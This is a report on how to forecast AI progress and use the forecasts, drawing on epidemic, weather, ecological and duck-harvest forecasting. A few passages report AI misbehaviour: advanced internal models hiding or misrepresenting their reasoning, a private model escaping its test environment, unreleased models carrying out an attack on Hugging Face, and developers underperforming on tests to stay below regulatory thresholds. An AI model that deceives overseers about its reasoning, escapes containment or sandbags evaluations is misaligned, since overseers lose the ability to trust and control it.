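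New conditions can ruin some models, or some parts of a model, without ruining others. The Bailey's models still predicted well one month ahead because they relied heavily on the latest counts. The estimated effect of recent counts changed much less between the two kinds of plot than the effects of temperature and rain did. Similarly, an AI forecast that starts from the latest score may stay accurate for a quarter or two after a change in how progress happens, even if its assumptions about computing power are out of date.

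Models fitted to data from the plots without kangaroo rats gave poor central forecasts for the ordinary plots, but their forecast ranges were also wider, so their probability scores worsened less.

Dumandan and colleagues had years of data from both conditions, and each condition was fairly stable. AI forecasters lack this advantage because nobody has data from a period in which AI did most AI research.

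### What the epidemic forecast hubs found

Epidemics are a closer comparison, because new variants appear, governments impose and lift restrictions, and people change their behaviour, sometimes within a forecast's lead time. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began supporting open contests to forecast influenza in the 2013–14 flu season. According to *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States*, this experience helped the CDC and its partners set up a COVID-19 hub quickly in early 2020.

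The hubs work much like the ecologists' challenge. Every week, teams submit probability forecasts in one format, mostly for one to four weeks ahead. The organisers archive the forecasts and score them against a no-change baseline, which is the latest weekly number with a range based on past week-to-week changes. They also publish a combined forecast, usually the median of the teams' values at each percentile. By May 2022 the COVID-19 hub had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. For influenza in 2024–25, the organisers asked each model for 23 percentiles in 53 areas at three lead times (*Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*), a total of 3,657 numbers a week.

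Three evaluations allow a comparison between targets: *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022); *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024); and *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024). The last column shows how often results fell inside the combined forecast's 95% ranges when that forecast was performing poorly.

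| Target | Models that beat the baseline | Combined forecast's error | Results inside its 95% ranges at bad times |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | 18 of 28 | 39% below baseline | Under 80% in some waves |
| COVID-19 cases by state, 2020–21 | 7 of 22 | Below baseline | Under 50% in growth phases |
| Influenza admissions, 2021–22 | 6 of 23 | 18% below baseline | 75% one week ahead, 62% four weeks ahead |
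| Influenza admissions, 2022–23 | 12 of 18 | 23% below baseline | 29% one week ahead, 15% four weeks ahead |

The combined forecast was the most dependable. For COVID-19 deaths it had the lowest error, although it made the best forecast less often than any other model. It was the only model to rank in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Individual models were erratic, and each was the best for some state in some week. A model that is far too high or too low has little effect on a median, so users don't need to know beforehand which model is about to fail. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports that a combined forecast also consistently beat its component models in Australia.

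An AI challenge should start with a simple median of teams' forecasts, because it would have far fewer rounds than influenza forecasting from which to estimate weights. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tried six ways of giving more weight to teams with good recent scores, using three influenza seasons. At least one beat the simple median each season, but none did so consistently. A median weighted by the previous six weeks of scores was better in the first two seasons and worse in the third, when admissions had several peaks. When conditions change quickly, the team that did best last month may do badly next month. In the first season, two of the weighted averages had about 3.5 times the simple median's error for national admissions.

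The combined forecasts were least accurate when the numbers were changing fastest. Models of COVID-19 deaths generally predicted too few while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The worst weeks for the 2022–23 influenza forecasts were in November and December, during a steep early rise and the peak that followed.

Forecasts of COVID-19 cases were so unreliable that the CDC stopped publishing them in December 2021. In the last set it published, as the Omicron variant spread, reported cases fell outside the forecasts' 95% range in most places at every lead time. Many teams had by then received weekly results for more than a year, but they had not learned to anticipate a sharp rise or to state enough uncertainty about one. In Germany and Poland, the combined case forecast failed to beat a no-change baseline three and four weeks ahead. *National and subnational short-term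 forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* notes that cases were especially hard to anticipate in autumn 2020, when governments were changing restrictions rapidly.

Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by a few weeks, and nearly all the models of deaths used case data. Case forecasters had no such early signal. The same distinction probably applies to forecasts of AI. Businesses adopt AI and pay for it after companies release models, so forecasters of adoption and revenue can watch the releases. Forecasters of benchmark records have much less information before a release.

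The hubs' results suggest that a combined forecast from an AI challenge could beat a simple baseline on average but would still probably miss a sudden acceleration or slowdown. AI forecasters might do somewhat better with a trend baseline than epidemiologists did with a no-change one, but a trend baseline also fails when the pace changes.

### When people react to a forecast

For almost a century, economists have argued about forecasts that alter their own outcomes. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that any authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Traffic predictions can invalidate themselves in the same way, because drivers switch to a road that an app predicts will be clear and fill it up. Other predictions make themselves come true. If a website predicts that a visitor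 will like a video and displays it prominently, that placement can lead the visitor to watch it.

When AI companies train towards a benchmark because the public watches it, the trend in scores usually already includes the effect. A forecast is harder to check when the forecast itself changes what people do, as a warning about incidents might.

Suppose a serious AI incident has a 40% chance of happening next quarter if nobody publishes a forecast. Companies tighten their security when they see a high number, so each 10 percentage points in the published forecast lowers the true probability by 5 points. A forecaster who publishes 40% therefore reduces the chance to 20%. Over many such quarters, incidents happen half as often as she predicted, and her average Brier score is 0.20. A rival who privately forecast 20% scores 0.16 and looks more accurate, although the first forecaster's warnings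 prevented half the incidents that would otherwise have happened.

She could instead publish a number that allows for the reaction. If she publishes 27%, the chance falls from 40% to about 27%, and her forecast is right. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that such a number exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. As the published probability goes from 0 to 100%, the resulting chance starts at or above it and ends at or below it, so at some point the two must be equal.

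But real reactions can be abrupt. Imagine that a government suspends new releases whenever the published probability reaches 30%, and that a suspension cuts the true chance from 40% to 5%. Any forecast below 30% is then too low and any forecast of 30% or more is too high, so no published forecast can be correct. Even without a threshold, the forecaster would have to know how strongly companies react to forecasts, which nobody has measured for AI.

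For most targets, the reaction to a forecast is probably small. A forecast that 27% of businesses will use AI next quarter gives few businesses a reason to change their plans. The problem would grow if a forecasting challenge became influential, and it would be worst for forecasts of serious incidents, which are the ones governments and companies most want to act on.

Conditional forecasts partly solve the problem of warnings being scored as errors because people acted on them. A forecaster could say that the chance of an incident is 40% if companies keep their present safeguards and 5% if the government suspends releases. At the end of the quarter, the organisers check which condition held and score only that forecast. If her warning leads to a suspension, she is scored on the 5% forecast.

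The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub is the best test of this method so far. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. In nearly every round, the organisers chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a variant spread, and set a high and a low value for each. Four to nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for all four combinations, 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

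These projections can be wrong because their assumptions didn't come true or because the model was bad. To separate these causes, the researchers scored only the scenarios that turned out closest to reality, and only until an unforeseen variant became dominant. This left 31% of the projected weeks. In those weeks, the combined projection had 39% less error than a no-change forecast for hospital admissions and 58% less for deaths. Its 95% ranges contained about 80% of the results, twice as many as the typical individual model's did.

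The method had clear weaknesses. Unforeseen variants made scenarios obsolete after 22 weeks on average, and the teams typically published five weeks into that period. One round was obsolete before it came out. The combined projection also showed an increase in only 24% of the periods when numbers were increasing. Choosing the most realistic scenario afterwards gives the projections an advantage that an ordinary forecast doesn't have. In 18 of 42 comparisons, the most realistic scenarios did not produce the most accurate projections, so some projections were more accurate despite less realistic assumptions.

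From 2022, the organisers included a hypothetical new variant in their scenarios, and those scenarios lasted much longer. An AI challenge could do the same by asking for one forecast that assumes no major new training method and another that assumes one. Its organisers would need to be able to tell within the quarter which assumption held. LEAP's forecasts that depend on the speed of AI progress until 2030 don't meet that requirement.

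Users can also misread conditional forecasts. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* reviews the models behind England's reopening and concludes that modellers should have said more clearly that they were projecting plausible scenarios, not making detailed forecasts. Users could also mistake the gap between two conditional forecasts for the effect of a policy. Governments are more likely to suspend releases when they already expect trouble, so incidents could be more common in quarters with a suspension even if suspensions prevent some of them.

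### Results that companies keep private

An AI company can keep a new model secret for as long as it likes, whereas weather services share their observations, and people in a storm would know about it even if the services stopped sharing.

The gap between private and public models may now be large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and gave no figure for the size of the gap, but some of the evidence is public. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic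 presented in November, and unreleased OpenAI models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face.

Secrecy could also create false trends. Suppose the best private model's time horizon doubles every four months, and companies release each model four months after finishing it. They then become more cautious, and over the next eight months the delay grows to twelve months. At the end of those eight months, the best public model is the same as at the beginning, but the best private model's time horizon has quadrupled. Forecasters who saw only the public record would conclude that progress had stopped, and they would score well for predicting no change because their forecasts would be checked against that same record.

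Forecasting public models makes sense for adoption and revenue, because most people and businesses use no others. It makes less sense for dangerous incidents and the pace of AI research, because a private model can escape its test environment and a company can use one for research.

Organisers could ask companies to state, at each release, when they finished training the model, so that forecasters could predict the delay between training and release. They could also ask companies to deposit internal scores with an auditor, who would publish them six months later. Forecasters could then use this late but accurate data to correct their estimates of past private progress. Companies have some reason to refuse, because even old scores could help competitors. The models they most want to keep quiet about may also be the ones that matter most. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models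 sometimes hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it, so companies may not know everything about their own models.

### A few companies and a few releases

A storm in Canada and a heatwave in India on the same day give a weather model two fairly separate tests. In AI, three releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could set most of a quarter's benchmark records, so fifty forecasting questions may provide only a handful of independent tests.

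The epidemic hubs had the same problem on a much larger scale. Cramer and colleagues analysed 556,050 predictions of deaths, but these covered 55 places over 79 weeks and only a few national waves. They report that correlated errors across places, weeks and lead times made it hard to compare models rigorously. Their conclusion about the combined forecast is still convincing because it beat the baseline in every location, but small differences between the leading models are much less convincing.

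An AI forecasting challenge can make its comparisons more trustworthy by treating each quarter as one trial. The organisers would put the quarter's targets on a common scale, average the difference between two forecasters' scores across them, and record who won. If the two were equally good and the quarters were independent, a given one of them would win at least seven quarters out of eight only 3.5% of the time. Two years of results could therefore provide reasonable evidence of a large difference. However, among fifty entrants, someone would probably win that often by luck. Quarters also aren't fully independent, because a forecaster who expects fast progress will keep winning for as long as a boom lasts.

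The organisers can also choose targets that depend on more people. The number of employees who use AI every day, for example, depends on millions of separate decisions, so one delayed model hardly affects it. These targets change more slowly, though, so a simple trend may predict them almost as well as a skilled forecaster does.

One advantage of having so few actors is that forecasters can follow three or four companies closely, including their spending on data centres, job advertisements and announced release dates. These provide evidence of the companies' plans, which has no equivalent in weather forecasting. Such evidence might make individual forecasts more accurate, but the organisers would still have just as few independent tests.

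### From three months to ten years

Forecasts usually get worse with lead time, and some systems have a limit that better observations can barely extend. If a weather model's starting temperature is off by 0.5°C and the error doubles every two days, it reaches 8°C after eight days, and the forecast is useless. Halving the starting error with better instruments makes the forecast last ten days instead of eight, and halving it again adds only two more. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest, so even nearly perfect instruments could not extend detailed forecasts much beyond two or three weeks.

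Climate scientists can still make useful statements about 2060 because they predict averages, such as how often a city will have heatwaves, rather than the weather on a particular day. They make these predictions under an assumed concentration of greenhouse gases, and today's winds have almost no influence on the results. Dietze and colleagues note that uncertainty about the present state of the atmosphere is the largest source of error in weather forecasts, while long-range ecological projections depend mainly on scenarios.

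A good record of forecasting weather is poor evidence that a model can forecast climate. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air barely changes in a week, so a weather model could leave out its growth and still predict next Tuesday's rain. Many influences on AI also change little in one quarter, including electricity supply, laws, and how much research still needs human judgement. A forecaster could be wrong about all of them and still do well in a quarterly challenge by extending the latest trend.

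A simple calculation shows how little short-range scores can reveal. One model assumes that the METR time horizon doubles every four months. Another assumes that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. They predict the following growth:

| Time ahead | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
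| 1 year | 8-fold | 10.5-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | About 420-fold |

The two models make identical forecasts for the first quarter. After a year they differ by less than a third, while METR's measurements are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. By the time the data clearly favour one of them, the faster model may already imply enormous changes. (It would predict infinite growth after 40 months, so in reality something would have to slow it down.)

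Epidemic forecasts also got worse quickly as they looked further ahead. Across the COVID-19 teams, forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those one week ahead. Only two teams consistently forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors at that range were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. The biggest increase in error came from underestimating how far deaths could rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked people to forecast on both short and long timescales, and it found no link between their short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risks.

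Short-range checks can still test parts of a long-range argument. Climate modellers sometimes run their models as weather forecasts, because clouds form within hours and errors in how a model represents them soon show up. Forecasters who expect AI to automate research could likewise predict how much faster a company's researchers will work next quarter, and whether progress will speed up as much as their theory implies. If the researchers became twice as fast and progress hardly changed for several quarters, the forecasters would need a different argument for their ten-year forecast. Such results would be more informative about 2036 than another correct forecast of a benchmark record.

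Forecasts of catastrophes that have never happened are the hardest to check. If no AI catastrophe happens in the next ten years (40 quarters), that record would still be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a chance of up to 7% per quarter, or about 26% per year. It would rule out little except the most pessimistic forecasts. Even this conclusion assumes that the risk stays constant, and a new, much more capable model could pose a far higher risk than any model in the record.

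Forecasters can practise on lesser events, such as break-ins by AI agents or failed attempts to shut a system down. Aviation regulators study near misses for the same reason, but they have records of many crashes, so they know which near misses tend to come before a crash. For AI, a forecaster could accurately predict the number of break-ins for years and still have no data on how often a break-in leads to a catastrophe.

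## Using the forecasts in decisions

A company doesn't need to know how often break-ins by AI agents lead to catastrophes to decide whether extra protection is worth buying next quarter. Meteorologists analyse such choices with the cost-loss model. Protection costs C, and without it a company loses L if the event happens. If the probability of the event is p, going unprotected costs pL on average, so the company should buy protection when

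p > C / L

Suppose tighter security costs $2 million a quarter and would prevent a $20 million loss from a break-in. The expense is justified if the chance of a break-in that quarter is above 2/20, or 10%. A forecast of 12% meets that threshold, even though a break-in probably won't happen. The threshold rises to 20% if the security would prevent only half of the loss. It should be lower if a single loss could bankrupt the company.

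### Who gains from an accurate forecast

In another invented example, break-ins happen in 12 of 100 quarters. A forecaster gives a 40% chance in 20 of the quarters, and 8 of those have a break-in. She gives a 5% chance in the other 80, and 4 of those have one. She is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 19% better than that of a constant 12% forecast. Three companies use her forecasts. Each would lose $20 million in a break-in, but they pay different prices for protection.

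| Protection per quarter | Threshold | Cost of best fixed policy | Cost with the forecast | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 2.5% | $50 million (always protect) | $50 million | None |
| $2 million | 10% | $200 million (always protect) | $120 million | $80 million |
| $10 million | 50% | $240 million (never protect) | $240 million | None |

The middle company buys protection in only 20 quarters, for $40 million, and loses $80 million in the four break-ins that the forecaster thought unlikely. With perfect foresight it would have spent $24 million, so the forecasts save it $80 million of a possible $176 million, or 45%. The other two companies gain nothing, because her lowest forecast is above the first company's threshold and her highest is below the third's.

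A forecast can beat chance and come with honest uncertainty estimates, as Dietze and colleagues ask, and still be worthless to some users. Before choosing targets, organisers of a forecasting challenge should therefore ask likely users what actions they could take, what those actions would cost and how probable an event would have to be for them to act. Dietze and colleagues also recommend that forecasters work with managers for years and calculate which uncertainties affect a decision, because reducing the others won't help anyone choose.

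### Evidence that forecasts pay

Hurricanes provide one of the better measurements of the value of forecasts. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (2024), the economists Renato Molina and Ivan Rudik studied forecasts for major US hurricanes since 2005, spending on protection before landfall, and the cost of damage and rebuilding afterwards. Forecasts of stronger wind led to more protective spending, and damage was higher where forecasters had underestimated the wind. Molina and Rudik estimated that improvements in forecasts since 2007 had reduced the total cost of a hurricane by 19%, or about $5 billion on average. They had to infer some of the protective spending from an economic model, so the exact figure is uncertain.

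Hurricane forecasts are valuable partly because people can do something useful in the few days before the storm. Some ecological forecasts also arrive in time for people to act on them. Maven's Notebook's *DELTA ISB*, a report of a talk by Michael Dietze, describes a reservoir in Virginia where researchers predict one to two weeks ahead when the layers of water will mix, which can harm water quality. The managers use that time to order supplies and schedule staff. On the US West Coast, fishers receive daily maps showing where they are likely to catch sharks, sea lions or turtles by accident. They use the maps voluntarily, which suggests that they find them worthwhile but doesn't show how much they save.

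### A rule for hunting ducks

American duck hunting has a much more formal link between forecasts and decisions. In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service began setting the rules for each season by a procedure agreed in advance. U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) explains how it worked for the 2025 season. The agency has only four options. In the Mississippi Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the country, these are:

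| Option | Season | Ducks per hunter per day |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | None | 0 |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 |
| Moderate | 45 days | 6 |
| Liberal | 60 days | 6, with a higher limit on female mallards |

In spring 2024, surveyors estimated that the middle of the continent had 6.61 million mallards, with a standard error of 0.25 million, and 5.16 million ponds. The agency updated its model of the mallard population with the new data. It then made a table showing which option would produce the largest total harvest over the long run for each combination of mallards, ponds and the previous season's rules. After a liberal season in 2024, the table's entry for 2025 was another liberal season. With 5 million mallards and 4 million ponds, it would have been a restrictive season, and with 4 million of each, a closed one. Surveyors count the ducks every spring, and the agency uses the results to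 correct the model before the next decision.

The agency used to decide after the spring count and just before the season. It now decides about a year earlier, so it has to predict further ahead. Its simulations suggested that the earlier decision would make little difference to the results.

For many years the agency used four models instead of one, because biologists disagreed about two things. Some thought every duck that hunters shot was an additional death, while others thought hunting deaths were offset by fewer natural ones. They also disagreed about how much worse ducks breed when there are many of them. Each model combined one view on hunting with one on breeding. The agency gave each a weight and updated it after every count:

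new weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to the count

Suppose two models start with equal weights. One predicts 7 million ducks and the other 8 million, both with a standard deviation of 1 million. The count is 7.2 million, so the first model's weight rises from 50% to 57%. After five years of similar results, it would be 82%.

Johnson (2011), in *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests*, reports that the four models began with equal weights. The agency's reports for 2003, 2007 and 2022 show how the weights changed:

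| Weights as of | Crowding reduces breeding only weakly | Hunting deaths are additional |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 50% | 50% |
| 2003 | 91% | 58% |
| 2007 | 90% | 60% |
| 2019 | Over 99% | 72% |

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service settled the question about breeding fairly quickly but learned slowly about the effect of hunting. By 2007 the new weights had made the policy more cautious, according to Johnson. But a model can gain weight because the other models do worse, so the table doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate. All four models underestimated the change in the population from 1998 to 1999, and the agency took this as a sign that they might all lack an important factor. It has since replaced them with a single model whose parameters it re-estimates every year.

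The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service also learned about the effects of its own rules. In 2002 it let hunting seasons start about a week earlier and end about a week later, and expected hunters to kill about 15% more mallards. It now puts the increase at about 4%, though it warns that only a controlled experiment could measure this reliably.

From 1998 to 2024 the season in the middle of the country was always liberal, so a fixed liberal rule would have led to the same seasons. By the cost-loss measure, the yearly forecasts therefore added no value in that period. They still offered protection, because the agency would have restricted hunting if mallard numbers had fallen far enough. The agency gained no experience with moderate or restrictive seasons, so its estimates for them still rest largely on assumptions. Deliberately varying the rules might not have helped much, however. Johnson and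 Kendall (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, expected the existing approach to do nearly as well as one that used some seasons partly as experiments.

The procedure's clearest benefit may be political. In *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (2015) credit it with reducing long-standing disputes over hunting rules, though all of them had worked on the programme or related research and so were not neutral judges. The rule is now under some pressure because the mallard count is the lowest in a generation, according to Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026). Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* nevertheless expects liberal seasons again in 2027–28, and the biologists it quotes blame the low count on drought and lost wetlands, not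 hunting.

A similar rule for AI would first require an agreed objective. The duck managers had one, the largest sustainable harvest, and still struggled. Johnson and Williams (1999), in *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, thought unresolved disagreements about values threatened the system more than technical problems did. People who disagree about how much AI risk is acceptable would disagree about L, and so about the threshold, even if they accepted the same forecast.

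### AI decisions with suitable timing

A forecast is useful only if it arrives early enough for someone to act. The lead times below are rough estimates of how long each action takes.

| Decision | Target | Lead time needed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing evaluations | Longest METR time horizon | 6–12 months | Commission longer tasks |
| Preparing security | Chance that a model will be able to carry out serious cyberattacks | A year or more | Protect model weights from theft |
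| Company safety triggers | Chance that the next model will reach a named risk level | 3–6 months | Finish and test safeguards |
| Regulators' staffing | Number of incident reports next year | 12 months | Approve and fill posts |
| Labour policy | New unemployment claims in occupations exposed to AI | 6–12 months | Fund retraining places |

Evaluators can use forecasts to decide when to start building harder tasks. Suppose their current tasks can measure time horizons of up to 16 hours, the longest that any model has reached is 4 hours, and that record doubles every four months. The tasks would then become too easy in eight months. If new ones take six months to build, evaluators must start within two months. If the doubling time could be as short as three months, the current tasks may last only six months, so evaluators should start now. An early start ties up some money, but it avoids a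 period when nobody can measure the strongest models.

Many triggers in company safety frameworks depend on tests of a model that is already trained. With a forecast, the company could start preparing sooner. If safeguards take four months to build, a company that waits for the test results will either have to delay the release by about four months or be tempted to release without them.

A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire can apply the cost-loss model to each additional post. Suppose an idle investigator costs $150,000 a year and each missing one costs $600,000 in delayed cases. The regulator should keep hiring until the chance of needing another falls to 25%. If the median forecast implies four investigators and the 75th percentile implies seven, the regulator should hire seven, and it would be understaffed if it relied on the median alone.

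Some labour policies need no forecast. US states extend unemployment benefits automatically when measured unemployment is high enough, and payments can start fairly soon afterwards. The share of employees who use AI daily would be a poor trigger for these payments, because people may use AI without losing their jobs. Forecasts are more useful for a training college, which needs teachers and equipment months before the students arrive.

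### Decisions that AI forecasts have changed

The clearest examples come from AI companies forecasting their own systems. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models to predict how best to use a given amount of computing power. They concluded that the company's model Gopher should have been about a quarter of the size and trained on about four times as much data. DeepMind trained such a model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computing power as Gopher, and it did better on most tests. The choice of model size and training data was a commercial decision, and a single training run could confirm the forecast.

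In June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach the "High" level of biological risk in its framework, and it described the safeguards it was building. In July it released ChatGPT agent with those safeguards, treating the model as "High" out of precaution because it lacked definitive evidence either way. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey had put only a 30% chance on such a rise that year, so a company that relied on that forecast might have prepared less. However, OpenAI had seen its models' unpublished results, and it might have built the safeguards without a forecast.

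Government decisions that changed because of a public AI forecast are much harder to find. Even a confident forecast leaves open what a government should do. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Anthropic's chief executive for expecting "powerful AI" within one or two years while asking governments to begin with transparency laws and add stricter rules later. Amodei argues that transparency would provide the evidence for better rules, and that overly detailed laws could become "safety theater". Transformer replies that governments move too slowly for this approach to work if his forecast is right.

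Legislators could reduce the conflict by passing stricter requirements now but having them take effect only if an agreed measure crosses a stated level. Companies would then face the extra rules only if progress was fast, and the rules would apply without the delay of passing a new law.

### Gaming and false alarms

A fixed threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. If a rule applies once a model scores 60% on a benchmark, the developer could put less effort into the test or postpone it until after release. This is less of a problem when independent evaluators run the tests, when the rule uses several measures, and when its requirements increase in small steps, so that a developer gains little by scoring 59%.

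People can also move the threshold. In 2003 the duck managers agreed not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. Five years later they stopped counting Alaskan birds in this population, so the threshold had to come down. The obvious adjustment gave 5.25 million, but simulations showed that closed seasons would become 70% more frequent. They chose 4.75 million, which the simulations suggested would keep the policy's performance about the same. A critic could still suspect that they chose the lower number to avoid closures. An AI trigger based on METR's time horizon would need similar changes whenever METR revised its tasks, so the people who write the rule should say how to convert the threshold before anyone knows which companies would benefit.

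False alarms can reduce trust. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

But even a sensible threshold produces some false alarms. A company that acts whenever the chance is 10% will sometimes buy protection that has a 90% chance of not being needed. In the example of the three companies, 12 of the middle company's 20 alarms were false, and it still saved $80 million. The sepsis tool had a worse problem, because doctors put up with the alerts and still missed most of the patients. Forecasters can protect their credibility by saying beforehand how many false alarms to expect. Users can respond to a low probability with something cheap and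 reversible, such as an extra test, and save expensive measures for higher probabilities.

### Monitoring and resilience

A forecast is worth having only when preparation takes longer than the warning that direct observation would give. If operators can stop a misbehaving agent within a minute, for example, they should watch it closely instead of forecasting when it will misbehave.

Other critics would rather spend the effort on limiting the damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it "must become central". They expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect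 how to coordinate a response when prevention fails. Companies invest too little in this coordination because each would bear its own costs while everyone shared the benefits. Mengesha's remedies include commitments made in advance, shared procedures and permanent forums, as in nuclear safety and pandemic planning. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues for putting resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy.

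The middle company's figures show what this might achieve. Suppose that for $0.5 million a quarter it could keep a response team that limits the loss from a break-in to $6 million. Over 100 quarters it would have these costs:

| Approach | Total cost | Total if the forecaster misses four more break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | $120 million | $200 million |
| Response team only | $122 million | $146 million |
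| Both | $114 million | $138 million |

When the forecasts are good, the two approaches cost about the same, and having both adds little. But if break-ins become more common in quarters that the forecaster thinks are safe, the response team is far better. This favours resilience for severe AI incidents, which are rare, poorly recorded and likely to increase when conditions change. Resilience doesn't work for harms that nobody can repair afterwards, such as the release of stolen model weights.

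Resilience also takes time to build, so someone has to decide in advance how much is needed. A response team that is large enough for today's use of AI agents may be too small in two years. Kapoor and colleagues themselves call for better evidence on AI progress and on how quickly people adopt it. Even if nobody can predict the next serious incident, forecasts of adoption could help a government decide how many responders to train, and forecasters could check those forecasts every quarter.
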